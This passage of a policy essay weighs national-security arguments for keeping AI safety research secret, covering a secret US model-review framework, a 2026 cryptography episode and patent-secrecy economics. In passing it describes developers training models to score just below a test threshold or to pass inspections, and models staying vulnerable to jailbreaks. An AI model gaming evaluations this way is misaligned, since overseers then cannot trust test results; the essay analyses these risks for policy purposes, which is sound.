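Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, agrees that the government should test frontier models rigorously. He objects that officials now choose which companies can release products and which customers get them first, with no law authorising this and no outside scrutiny. He writes that the administration has used regulatory power to play companies off against each other and has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on how the government may use their technology. Without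 the text of the rules, nobody can check whether a model was delayed because it was dangerous or because its maker was out of favour. Allen adds that these decisions affect economies and governments abroad, which have even less say in them than Americans do.

The government first responded with 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) was astonished at how quickly the pages came but judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the arrangement, and the terms on which companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

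On 30 October, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office refused despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index the office had to supply, which lists each record and the reason for withholding it.

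| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged advice and deliberation |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Privileged advice and deliberation |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June to September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

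The government's grounds for secrecy are strongest for the messages. It says the partners' names come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. A list of organisations with early access to the strongest hacking models would also help a foreign spy decide where to break in. The government identified the draft order as the record covering the legal authority for the framework. Governments usually keep drafts and lawyers' advice private, but here that means the public cannot read the legal basis for the reviews.

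The decision to withhold the framework itself is the most doubtful. The national-security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so the office is treating the terms of a voluntary programme as at least partly classified. Some of the text may warrant this, because a developer who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a description of the tests might help an attacker. But the office said it could not separate out even one passage for release. If the seven pages also cover ordinary procedure, such as how long a review takes and what happens when a company disagrees with the result, it is hard to see how releasing those passages could endanger anyone. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed.

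Secrecy about the US testing framework keeps other governments from copying it, a loss that has little to do with dangerous knowledge. A country that wants to test models before release has to work out who decides, how long the company must wait and who gets access first. Blomquist and colleagues count institutions and practices of this kind among the things that other countries can copy.

### CAISI in the autumn

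The Associated Press report of 8 November, which ABC News carried, confirmed that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked at the centre.

The centre was poorly placed to resist political pressure. In April a new director had lost the post within days of being appointed. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST had also served as acting director. The centre's annual budget of $10 million would have limited its output anyway, so secrecy may not explain every missing report. OpenAI, whose models it tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

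Critics of the new reporting line feared the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others thought staff closer to the president would have more influence and perhaps more money, which is a serious argument because the centre is so small.

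If the critics are right, some findings would be kept secret for reasons unrelated to security. An official might hold back a finding because it would help an attacker or because it would embarrass a company whose goodwill the president wants, and readers outside the government could not tell which.

The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. The comparison is fair for something like the DeepSeek hijacking test but weaker for hacking scores, because publishing those could help attackers, while a poor crash rating does not help anyone cause a crash.

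### Weaknesses in encryption

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but finding the primes from their product can take longer than anyone could wait. Someone who discovers a shortcut may be able to read other people's messages or forge their signatures.

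On 2 December the NSA and American technology firms announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than experts had believed. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost much of its value, and Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption, according to a Reuters report published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that by 5 December the government and the companies were coordinating their statements to calm people after a week of conflicting warnings.

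Anthropic (2026) posted one of those statements, written jointly with OpenAI, on its website. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. According to the statement, the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

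VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the private discussions had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. VandeHei was not sure that all three did, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three had. Those sources said Google's cryptography research had practically stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic had paused in October.

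The NSA was also considering longer-lasting rules, the same sources said. People in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see any significant code-breaking result first, and companies would limit how their customers could use AI in this area. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance rule would be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the failed export controls of the 1990s. Its legal basis is unclear where companies pay for the research themselves. Until now the NSA seems to have relied on the companies' consent.

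According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The companies are responsible for their own security, so the government cannot be sure that a result on their servers is safe. Banks, hospitals and governments also need years to replace their encryption, and a pause gives them more time before anyone has a working attack. In a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said it was right for the government to decide who sees what and when.

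The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the joint statement cites, similarly said that week that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies added that cryptographers trust a system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months of work. By some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause reduced the American lead by about two-thirds, if Chinese laboratories were working on the same mathematics during that time.

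The joint statement contains some evidence for the critics. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, so the discoveries did not depend on one team's rare insight. But both had frontier models and a great deal of computing power, and a laboratory without these might take much longer. The case for a pause is also stronger if the main danger is theft rather than independent discovery by rivals, because a rival cannot steal a result that nobody has produced yet.

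The pause left some non-American cryptographers facing the possibility that the government would classify their own work and bar them from reading it, according to one of Reuters' sources. US companies employ such researchers around the world and would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict the research to Americans.

This episode is an unusual case in the debate about AI safety research. The companies described the work as a pre-release test of what their models could do, which makes it an evaluation. But they withheld a mathematical discovery, which would be just as true and dangerous if a person had made it without AI.

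Other countries did get the most useful information, which was the remedy of switching to post-quantum cryptography. Experts designed it to withstand quantum computers, and it rests on different mathematics. NIST has published the standards, so a bank in Nairobi can adopt them without knowing how the attack works. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. But the bank has less information about which of its systems to fix first, and if VandeHei's dates are right, it heard the warning at least two months after the US government did, and possibly more than four.

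### Models that the government held back

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that it was not entirely clear why it kept this quiet. He did not name the models or his sources, so outsiders cannot check the claim. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, in nearly the same words as Protect Democracy's complaint, but he called the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking".

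He argues for the NSA's role on the practical ground that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to attack the strongest models in tests, or to deal with a sudden failure of encryption. CAISI, a small centre with no permanent director, could hardly do that work alone, which supports his argument.

If the report is accurate, the reviews have become much stricter than Executive Order 14409 suggests. This does not formally contradict the order, which forbids a licensing requirement, because a company that agrees to wait has not needed a licence. But after the June order against Anthropic, companies would think carefully before refusing a request from the same administration.

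Companies will more readily hand over unfinished models if bad results stay private, and private reviews let the NSA show a company exactly how an attack worked without showing everyone else. But this secrecy puts other developers at a disadvantage. If the agency held a model back because a new kind of attack defeated its safeguards, the company could fix the problem, while a developer in Seoul or a small American firm might release a model with the same fault a few months later. Nobody outside the reviews knows whether the agency warns such developers, even in general terms.

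## Security reasons for keeping safety research secret

"National security" can refer to at least six arguments for withholding safety research, which depend on different facts. None applies to the whole field. Most are reasons to think that s, the harm to security in the inequality u × r × L > s, is larger. The argument that safer technology makes rivals more reckless instead implies that r, the fall in accident risk abroad, could be negative.

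### Weaknesses in systems already in use

The most familiar argument has three premises:

1. An army, company or public service already relies on an AI system.
2. A research finding would show an opponent how to make that system fail.
3. The owner cannot repair or replace the system before the opponent could use the finding.

Therefore the owner should keep the finding secret until it has a repair.

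Even a short delay in publishing research can help if defenders use it. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) answers the objection that secrecy is futile because somebody else will publish the same thing. It points to computer security, where people who find a flaw often hold back the details until others can build defences.

Keeping a flaw secret helps more when the flaw can be repaired quickly. Suppose an opponent has a 5% chance each month of finding the flaw unaided. If the repair takes three months, there is an 86% chance that the opponent won't find the flaw before it is fixed. If nobody can repair the system and the army keeps it in service for three years, the chance that the opponent won't find the flaw in that time is 16%.

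Many weaknesses in AI models have no complete fix. Bucknall and colleagues note that models remain vulnerable to jailbreaking despite significant advances in training them. An owner who waits for a complete fix before disclosing a flaw may therefore wait indefinitely. During that time, hospitals and foreign developers with similar models do not learn that they share the flaw. A warning would let them protect themselves in other ways, such as by not using the model for important decisions.

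The security argument supports secrecy about operational details, such as which inputs make a particular drone fail and how often. For an attack that works on many systems, it supports delaying publication while the systems' owners prepare. It gives little reason to withhold an explanation of why a whole class of models fails, unless someone could build an attack from the explanation alone.

### Obedient weapons

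A developer may intend harm, and AI that follows its developer's intentions will then do that harm more effectively. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "bad principal problem". Applied to a rival state, it gives this argument:

1. Commanders hold back from using AI that they cannot predict or control.
2. A safety method makes AI do what its operator wants more dependably.
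3. A rival army with the method would field systems that it now distrusts.
4. The rival would use them against the home country or its allies.

Therefore the home country should keep the method from the rival.

The Pentagon can hardly dispute the second premise, that these methods make weapons more dependable, because it pays for them for that purpose. The third, that a rival won't deploy weapons it distrusts, is less certain, since armies sometimes deploy things they do not fully trust. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper on technology races, gives the example of a system that analyses intelligence, wrongly concludes that an attack is imminent and recommends striking first. If a rival is going to use such a system anyway, its enemies are safer if it works properly. Withholding the method therefore protects the home country only if the rival distrusts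 its weapon too much to deploy it.

Guest and colleagues want governments to keep malicious actors from building very capable AI, for example by denying them large computing clusters, and to limit the open release of the most powerful models so that nobody can strip out the safeguards. They do not propose keeping alignment research secret, so hospitals and small companies would still have access to safety methods. The restrictions should work better against a criminal group than against China, which already trains models close to the frontier.

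Some alignment research would be of little use to an army. OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to be as helpful as possible and then to be harmless. Guest and colleagues quote a tester who used the model between these two stages and said it did its best to satisfy any request, however vicious. A hostile commander would value the helpfulness training but would probably want to remove much of the harmlessness training. The security argument for secrecy applies to methods that improve an operator's control, help a system recognise its own uncertainty or keep it working under attack, but hardly to misuse filters or to teaching models to refuse dangerous requests.

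Keeping a method secret also does less for security if the rival already has one as good. Commercial developers everywhere need models that follow instructions, so a rival's own companies will have solved much of that problem for their customers. The case for secrecy is strongest when a method removes an obstacle specific to military use, which is also when civilians lose the least from secrecy.

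### Safety work that strengthens AI

Some safety methods also make AI more capable. Publishing such a method reduces the home country's lead if a rival doesn't already have it but has the computers and engineers to use it. A government that values its lead therefore has a reason to keep the method secret.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish this worry from the fear that safety research will advance the most capable AI everywhere. Secrecy is a poor answer to the second fear, because the country that keeps the research secret will still build stronger systems. They point out that a state that considers the extra capability too dangerous may have reason not to do the research at all, even on its own.

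Guest and colleagues describe several ways safety research can speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made GPT-4 more useful, which probably made customers more willing to pay for it and left OpenAI with more money to train the next model. Safety research can also inspire work on capabilities. Researchers who extended the amount of text a model can handle wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability. Warnings can speed up development too, because telling people that AI could be extremely dangerous also tells them it could be extremely powerful. Worries about large-scale risk played some part in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

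However, the accidental contributions of safety researchers may add little to AI capabilities, because a great many people already work on capabilities directly. Guest and colleagues make this argument about interpretability, where it is fairly convincing. It is weaker for training methods, because training models on human feedback has been a commercial success.

If a developer with no interest in safety would adopt a safety method, the method probably improves performance, and the argument for secrecy applies. But such methods would also spread furthest without regulation or persuasion. In the inequality, u and s tend to be high together, so a state that withholds whatever strengthens AI will often withhold the safety methods that foreign developers are most likely to use.

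One compromise is to share such findings only with people who work on safeguards. Guest and colleagues suggest considering this but expect it to often be the wrong choice, because fewer people can then check the finding or build on it. They would prefer public funders to favour work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it adds to usefulness, such as detecting when a system behaves in an unfamiliar way or building models with deliberate faults to study them. Such work gives a rival little, so a government that follows their advice will have fewer results worth hiding.

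### Tests that teach and tests that wear out

Capability tests give rise to two separate arguments for secrecy, one of which is that the test materials may be dangerous. To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, testers need hard questions, correct answers and techniques that draw out the model's best performance. If those materials contain knowledge that an attacker lacks and could act on, publishing them would help the attacker make a pathogen. The NSA had similar reasons for restricting cryptography work in 2026, though its main fear was theft.

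Bucknall and colleagues add two less obvious ways that safety research could help someone do harm. A test with a numerical score lets anyone who wants to build a dangerous system measure progress towards it. Techniques used in testing to draw out a model's abilities also work outside the test. For example, telling models to "think step by step" significantly improved their performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

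Whittlestone and Ovadya say the danger depends on whether malicious people notice the research, what skills and resources they would need to use it, and whether using it would be worth the effort. A few questions whose answers only an expert with a laboratory could exploit are much less dangerous than a program that anyone can run. Whittlestone and Ovadya also warn that restricting research concentrates control over AI in a few wealthy groups and nations. A government that cannot see any part of a test has to trust whoever ran it.

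Their remedy is to decide separately what to release, when, and to whom. For a test on biological weapons, a laboratory could publish the procedure, the software and perhaps the scores, while restricting the questions, the answers and the best techniques for getting a model to answer. The argument that publication is dangerous doesn't apply to most tests for bias or false statements, because their contents would not help anyone build a weapon.

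The other argument is that a test becomes less useful once its questions are public, because models may have been trained on them. Testers should therefore keep even harmless questions secret.

Suppose a model refuses 60% of dangerous requests of a certain kind, and a test contains 100 such requests. If its developer trains it to refuse 80 of them and its behaviour otherwise stays the same, it will refuse those 80 and about 12 of the other 20. It will score about 92% on the test but still refuse only 60% of new requests of that kind.

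Testers can avoid this without keeping the whole test secret. If they publish 80 requests and keep 20 back, they can detect the practice when a model scores 100% on the published requests but 60% on the rest. Foreign developers can still use the published requests to find faults in their own models, and outside experts can check them for mistakes. Bucknall and colleagues also cite early demonstrations of secure environments in which one party tests another's model without revealing the questions. They note that chasing a high score can do good when the test measures safety, although in the example the developer's effort taught the model nothing general.

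This argument therefore applies only to test questions held in reserve, and only until the testers stop using them. The argument from danger applies indefinitely, because instructions for making a pathogen are just as harmful after the test is retired.

### Rivals who feel safer

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. Guest and colleagues describe a version of it as the "dangerous valley": a system becomes safe enough that its developer gains from releasing it, but not safe enough for everyone else, who bear part of the harm if it fails. The argument for secrecy is as follows:

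1. A rival holds back from a dangerous use of AI because it fears an accident.
2. Shared safety knowledge reduces that fear.
3. The rival goes ahead, and the remaining danger is greater than the danger while it held back.

Therefore sharing the knowledge leaves both countries less safe.

Stafford and colleagues built a mathematical model that shows when this happens. Two states race to be the first to gain a decisive advantage from a new military technology. The race proceeds in rounds:

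1. Each state has a level of knowledge, 1, 2 or 3, and both can see both levels.
2. Each state chooses whether to wait or to deploy the technology. It can deploy any version up to its own level. More powerful versions are more likely to win.
3. A state at level 1 or 2 that deploys the most powerful version it can build causes a disaster with probability δ₀. If it deploys a version one level below its knowledge, the probability is δ₁, which is smaller. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and causes no disasters.
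4. The race ends if somebody wins or causes a disaster. Otherwise each state below level 3 has a chance α of rising one level, and a new round begins.

Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner of the race loses nothing and the loser loses e, a number between 0 and 1 that Stafford and colleagues call enmity. If e is close to 1, a state regards its rival's victory as almost as bad as a disaster. Waiting gives a state time to learn how to deploy safely but also gives its rival time to win.

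The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of plans where neither state would gain by changing only its own. When there are several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues choose the one with the lowest total risk of disaster.

A safety advance that lowers δ₀ makes each use of the most powerful version less dangerous, but it may also lead states to use that version when they would otherwise have waited. The following totals use the settings from the working paper's charts, where one state is at level 2, the other is at level 1, δ₁ is 5% and α is 25%. An attempt fails harmlessly 50% of the time with a level-1 version and 5% with a level-2 version.

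| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version (δ₀) | Total risk of disaster, low enmity (e = 0.3) | Total risk of disaster, high enmity (e = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

With low enmity and a δ₀ of 25%, both states wait. If the weaker one catches up, they deploy only a less powerful version. Lowering δ₀ to 15% makes them both deploy their most powerful versions at once, and the total risk quadruples. Lowering it to 6% instead removes most of that increase, but the total risk is still slightly higher than it was at 25%. With high enmity, the states deploy their most powerful versions even when δ₀ is 25%, so every reduction in δ₀ lowers the total risk.

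Sharing safety knowledge is sure to help when rivals would deploy their most powerful systems anyway, but it can do harm when they are cautious and the advance is just large enough to end their caution. Stafford and colleagues mention autonomous weapons, which major powers had held back from fielding without a human in control, partly for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might end that restraint. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful system safer so that states prefer it.

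This complicates the usual case for secrecy, because governments most want to hide research from their worst enemies, yet in the model, sharing a safety advance with those rivals is most likely to reduce the danger of an accident. When governments share with friendly competitors, as they do most readily, the advance must be larger before the total risk falls.

Shared knowledge may also help the weaker state catch up, which is a different effect from making a given version safer. Let p be the chance that an attempt with a level-1 version ends the race. Under certain conditions, including a low δ₁ and a moderate δ₀, the outcome depends on the product e × p:

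- If it is no more than 2δ₁, nobody deploys before mastering the technology, and there is no risk whether or not the weaker state catches up.
- If it is above 2δ₁ but below a further threshold, the weaker state waits while it is behind. Once it catches up, both states deploy, so the total risk rises.
- If it is above that threshold, the weaker state gambles while it is behind. Catching up lets it compete more safely, so the total risk falls.

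In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a highly hostile laggard that is not too far behind will "cut corners". People seem to behave similarly in games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to their opponents' latest moves. The experiment supports the psychological claim but can't show how a defence ministry would behave.

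The model assumes that a disaster is worse for each state than losing the race, and that learning proceeds at a fixed pace whatever the states spend. It counts only accidental disasters, not what the winner does with its victory. The main results held when Stafford and colleagues added a third state, removed the perfectly safe top level or let a disaster harm only the state that caused it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result for companies, which they think might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a speed g, set as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Developing together at the pace of safety pays at least as well as racing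 together if

λ ≥ (1 − g) × m,

where λ summarises the yearly risk of disaster from racing and m is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race.

If m is 10% a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, restraint is the better choice for firms once λ, the danger of running ahead of safety, reaches 5%. If safety advances at 80% of top speed, the threshold falls to 2%. Published research that speeds up safety work everywhere therefore makes restraint easier. Research that only makes it less dangerous to run ahead of safety lowers λ, which makes racing more attractive. Racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances, so faster safety progress does not guarantee restraint.

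Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can temporarily hide their most advanced systems, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy about what models can do may therefore encourage the recklessness that secrecy about safety methods is meant to prevent.

A state can also attach conditions to what it shares. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. In some cases, each side keeps the bargain out of self-interest and the risk falls. A state that publishes its research unconditionally gives up this bargaining power.

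Risk compensation is therefore a reason to keep a partial fix secret when sharing it could lead rivals to take up a dangerous use of AI that they now avoid. It doesn't apply to research that reveals a danger, because such research gives a cautious state more reason to wait.

### Areas where rivals could work together

Bucknall and colleagues rated the risks of working with a rival on four areas of safety research: verification, protocols, evaluations and infrastructure. Verification includes checking how much computing power a country used to train a model. Protocols are agreed procedures, for example for reporting accidents. Infrastructure includes shared computers and testing software.

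| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up or pull ahead | Leaks sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

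Bucknall and colleagues favour verification and protocols because of these ratings, though they do not rule out the other two. Protocols rate well because they mostly record what everybody already knows, though states sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own companies. Verification needs more care because inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a state that helps design a checking device could hide a flaw in it that lets the state fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws, which means secrecy would make this kind of safety research less secure.

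Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. A computing cluster meant for safety experiments could also train a weapon system, and a partner could tamper with it. But some parts carry little risk, such as general software for running tests. The risk also varies among evaluations. Work on whether tests are reliable is unlikely to reveal secrets, but jointly testing an AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks may require each side to disclose specialist knowledge.

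No area received a rating above moderate, but these ratings are expert judgements of general categories, not measurements. The list also leaves out new training methods and tools for inspecting a model's internals, so it does not settle the hardest cases, where safety and capability are most difficult to separate. It also concerns joint work, which is riskier than publication in one respect, because it gives a rival the chance to sabotage the experiment.

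### Separating safety from capability

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", at least if it does not spill over too much into openness about other things. He was much more worried about releasing source code and scientific insights, which could narrow the gap between competitors in the final stages of a race to build AI far more capable than people.

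In a close race, the leader would lose its lead by taking extra time to make its system safe or by using a safer but much slower version. If making an advanced system safe takes six more months after everything else is finished, a developer with a long lead can take that time, but one whose rivals are weeks behind would be overtaken. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer far ahead could use it and keep its lead. With enough competitors near the frontier, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

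Outsiders, on the other hand, may be especially helpful with safety. Bostrom thinks that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get more objective feedback on what a system can do. Independent experts could correct that bias, and they may also care more about safety, since they don't profit from the product.

The rule works only where researchers can reveal a safety technique without revealing much else. The safeguard in Bostrom's example of a slow but safe system is easy to separate because it makes AI weaker, but rivals in a close race would have little wish to copy it. With human feedback, the same technique teaches a model both to refuse requests and to be useful, so researchers cannot publish the safety method without also revealing how to make models more useful.

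A safety technique may also depend on the system it controls. Bostrom considers the possibility that developers can invent some necessary safeguard only after building the rest of an advanced AI. A paper explaining that safeguard would have to describe the system, and outsiders might need access to the system to check the safeguard.

Researchers can often avoid this problem by demonstrating a method on a model that is already public. For example, a tool for reading a model's internal calculations might first appear in a paper about an open model, which would reveal nothing to rivals about the strongest secret one. IARPA did something similar when it published detectors tested on models built for the purpose. However, the method may fail on the stronger model without the public knowing.

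Bostrom's distinction therefore holds well for verification, accident reports and warnings about risks, fairly well for inspection tools, and poorly for training methods. He adds that scientific results released long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway. This makes openness less risky today, but the argument weakens as AI approaches that stage.

### Which arguments apply to which research

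An official can publish some kinds of results from a project and withhold others. The security arguments for secrecy overlap most for training methods, but withholding these also deprives other countries of the most benefit.

| Kind of research | Exposes systems in use | Makes a rival's weapons more usable | Strengthens AI in general | Teaches the danger | Wears out a test | Encourages rivals to take risks |
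|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | No | Yes, if they improve the operator's control | Often | Rarely | No | Yes, if the improvement is partial |
| Inspection tools | Only results on particular systems | Somewhat | Sometimes | Rarely | Possibly, if developers train models to pass inspection | Somewhat |
| Capability tests | Only results on particular systems | Rarely | Slightly, through techniques that draw out abilities | Yes, for weapons and cyberattacks | Yes, while the questions are in use | Only if good results create false confidence |
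| Attack findings | Yes, until owners can respond | No | Rarely | Yes, if they include a working method | Sometimes | No, since they give reasons for caution |
| Verification methods | Only if they reveal details of hardware or security | No | Rarely | No | No | No, since they make restraint easier to check |

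## How much secrecy slows progress elsewhere

Nobody has measured how much keeping an AI safety finding secret slows developers in other countries. Economists have measured similar losses for inventions, scientific papers and defence research, and the history of cryptography shows how long outsiders took to rediscover some state secrets.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used that date to study the effects of secrecy. An inventor who applied in 1940 might have had to keep the invention secret for five years, while one who applied in 1945 had to wait only a few months.

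Officials tended to pick important inventions for secrecy, and later inventors would have cited these more often anyway. Gross therefore compared secret patents with open ones from the same technical class and filing year, and examined whether the gap in citations depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. As a check, he did the same for about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open, and found no such pattern.

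A patent lists earlier patents that closely resemble it, so the citations a patent later receives are a rough measure of follow-on work. Among applicants without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive at least one citation than those filed in 1940, after allowing for differences between the years. The missing citations would mainly have come from inventions filed three or four years later, and the gap then faded. A round of improvements was missing, though inventors had not permanently forgotten the secret ideas.

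Government research contractors showed no detectable loss, possibly because they could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. The loss fell on people outside this group of contractors and suppliers, and most foreign developers would be outside it too.

Secrecy also drove firms away from the affected fields. A firm whose wartime applications in a field were all secret became 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s, compared with a firm that had almost no secret applications there. The difference was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Some of these firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks it is more likely that they did less research, because small firms reacted most and large firms find it easier to rely on trade secrets.

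The orders achieved their purpose. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books only once the orders ended in 1945. The orders may have done limited damage to American invention overall, since the fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war. The citation records are incomplete because the Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947.

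De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied peacetime orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Nobody can cite an invention while it is secret, so they looked at citations to the earlier patents on which it had built. Suppose an engineer improves a known antenna and the government makes the improvement secret. Other engineers who would have learned from the improvement, and cited the original antenna's patent too, may never make their own inventions, so that patent receives fewer citations.

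They found 505 such earlier patents, each cited by an invention that stayed secret for more than three years. They matched these with 1,244 patents of the same class and age that had received exactly as many citations before the secrecy order. While the order was in force, the 505 patents received an average of 1.35 fewer citations each than the matched patents, a loss of about 40% relative to the whole sample's average of 3.31. With a statistical model better suited to small counts, the estimated loss was 29%.

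Five years after the secrecy ended and the patent was published, the gap had grown to about 2.5 citations, or 45% of the average. Gross, by contrast, found a gap that faded within several years.

The fall in citations might reflect inventors in sensitive fields who kept inventing but stopped filing patents for fear of a secrecy order. Defence contractors had the most reason to do this, yet their citations fell by only 27% of the average, compared with 72% for everyone else. Orders that lasted less than a year had no measurable effect, as expected, since patents then usually took about two years to be published anyway.

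De Rassenfosse and colleagues found no clear drop in citations from inventors within 100 kilometres of the earlier patent's owner, but citations from more than 1,000 kilometres away fell by a third. People nearby can learn from colleagues and former employees, whereas people far away depend more on documents. The study left out citations from abroad, so it does not measure the loss to other countries. But if distance matters this much within the United States, developers in Seoul or Nairobi probably lose at least as much as those in a distant American city.

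### A break between scientists

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) traces what happened when the First World War cut scientists in the Allied countries off from research in Germany and its partners, and vice versa. After the war, Allied scientists kept the other side's scientists out of most international conferences, a boycott that officially lasted until 1926.

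Stamps in Harvard's library show that a German chemistry journal arrived 26 days after publication before World War I, about 500 days after in 1917, and still about 100 days after in the early 1920s. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose only from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

In the papers of 160 leading journals, the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85%, relative to citations of research from home. Scientists were probably unaware of the new enemy papers rather than refusing to cite them out of spite, because they continued to cite the enemy's pre-war papers about as much as before.

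Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on scientists' own work by comparing fields that had relied on the other side's best research with fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended on foreign work more than American biologists had. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the other side's research also produced less work that later earned Nobel nominations and fewer new concepts that appeared in patents.

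Scientists lost more output when the missing research was of higher quality. Those who had relied on the most cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3%. A state that keeps a few outstanding findings secret may therefore do more harm than one that withholds many ordinary reports.

The war also disrupted science in other ways, but the results held up when the study allowed for changes specific to each side and field, and when it left out chemists, who did the most weapons work. The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI safety. The break stopped conferences and delayed nearly everything the other side published, while a classified AI project removes some findings from a field that otherwise still exchanges papers. The effect of a few secret projects should therefore be much smaller than 30%.

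### Defence research that benefits other countries

Some critics argue that secrecy keeps the benefits of military research from civilians. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) tested a related question: whether government research funding discourages companies from doing their own research. It used 23 years of data on 26 industries in rich countries and records of 12,586 French firms.

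The study found that a 10% rise in government-funded research in an industry led companies in that industry to increase their own research spending by about 5% the following year. Governments may give more money to industries that are already doing well or badly, which would distort a simple comparison, so the study used changes in national defence budgets. When a country increases its military research after an attack, for example, aerospace gets far more of the money than textiles, regardless of how either industry is doing.

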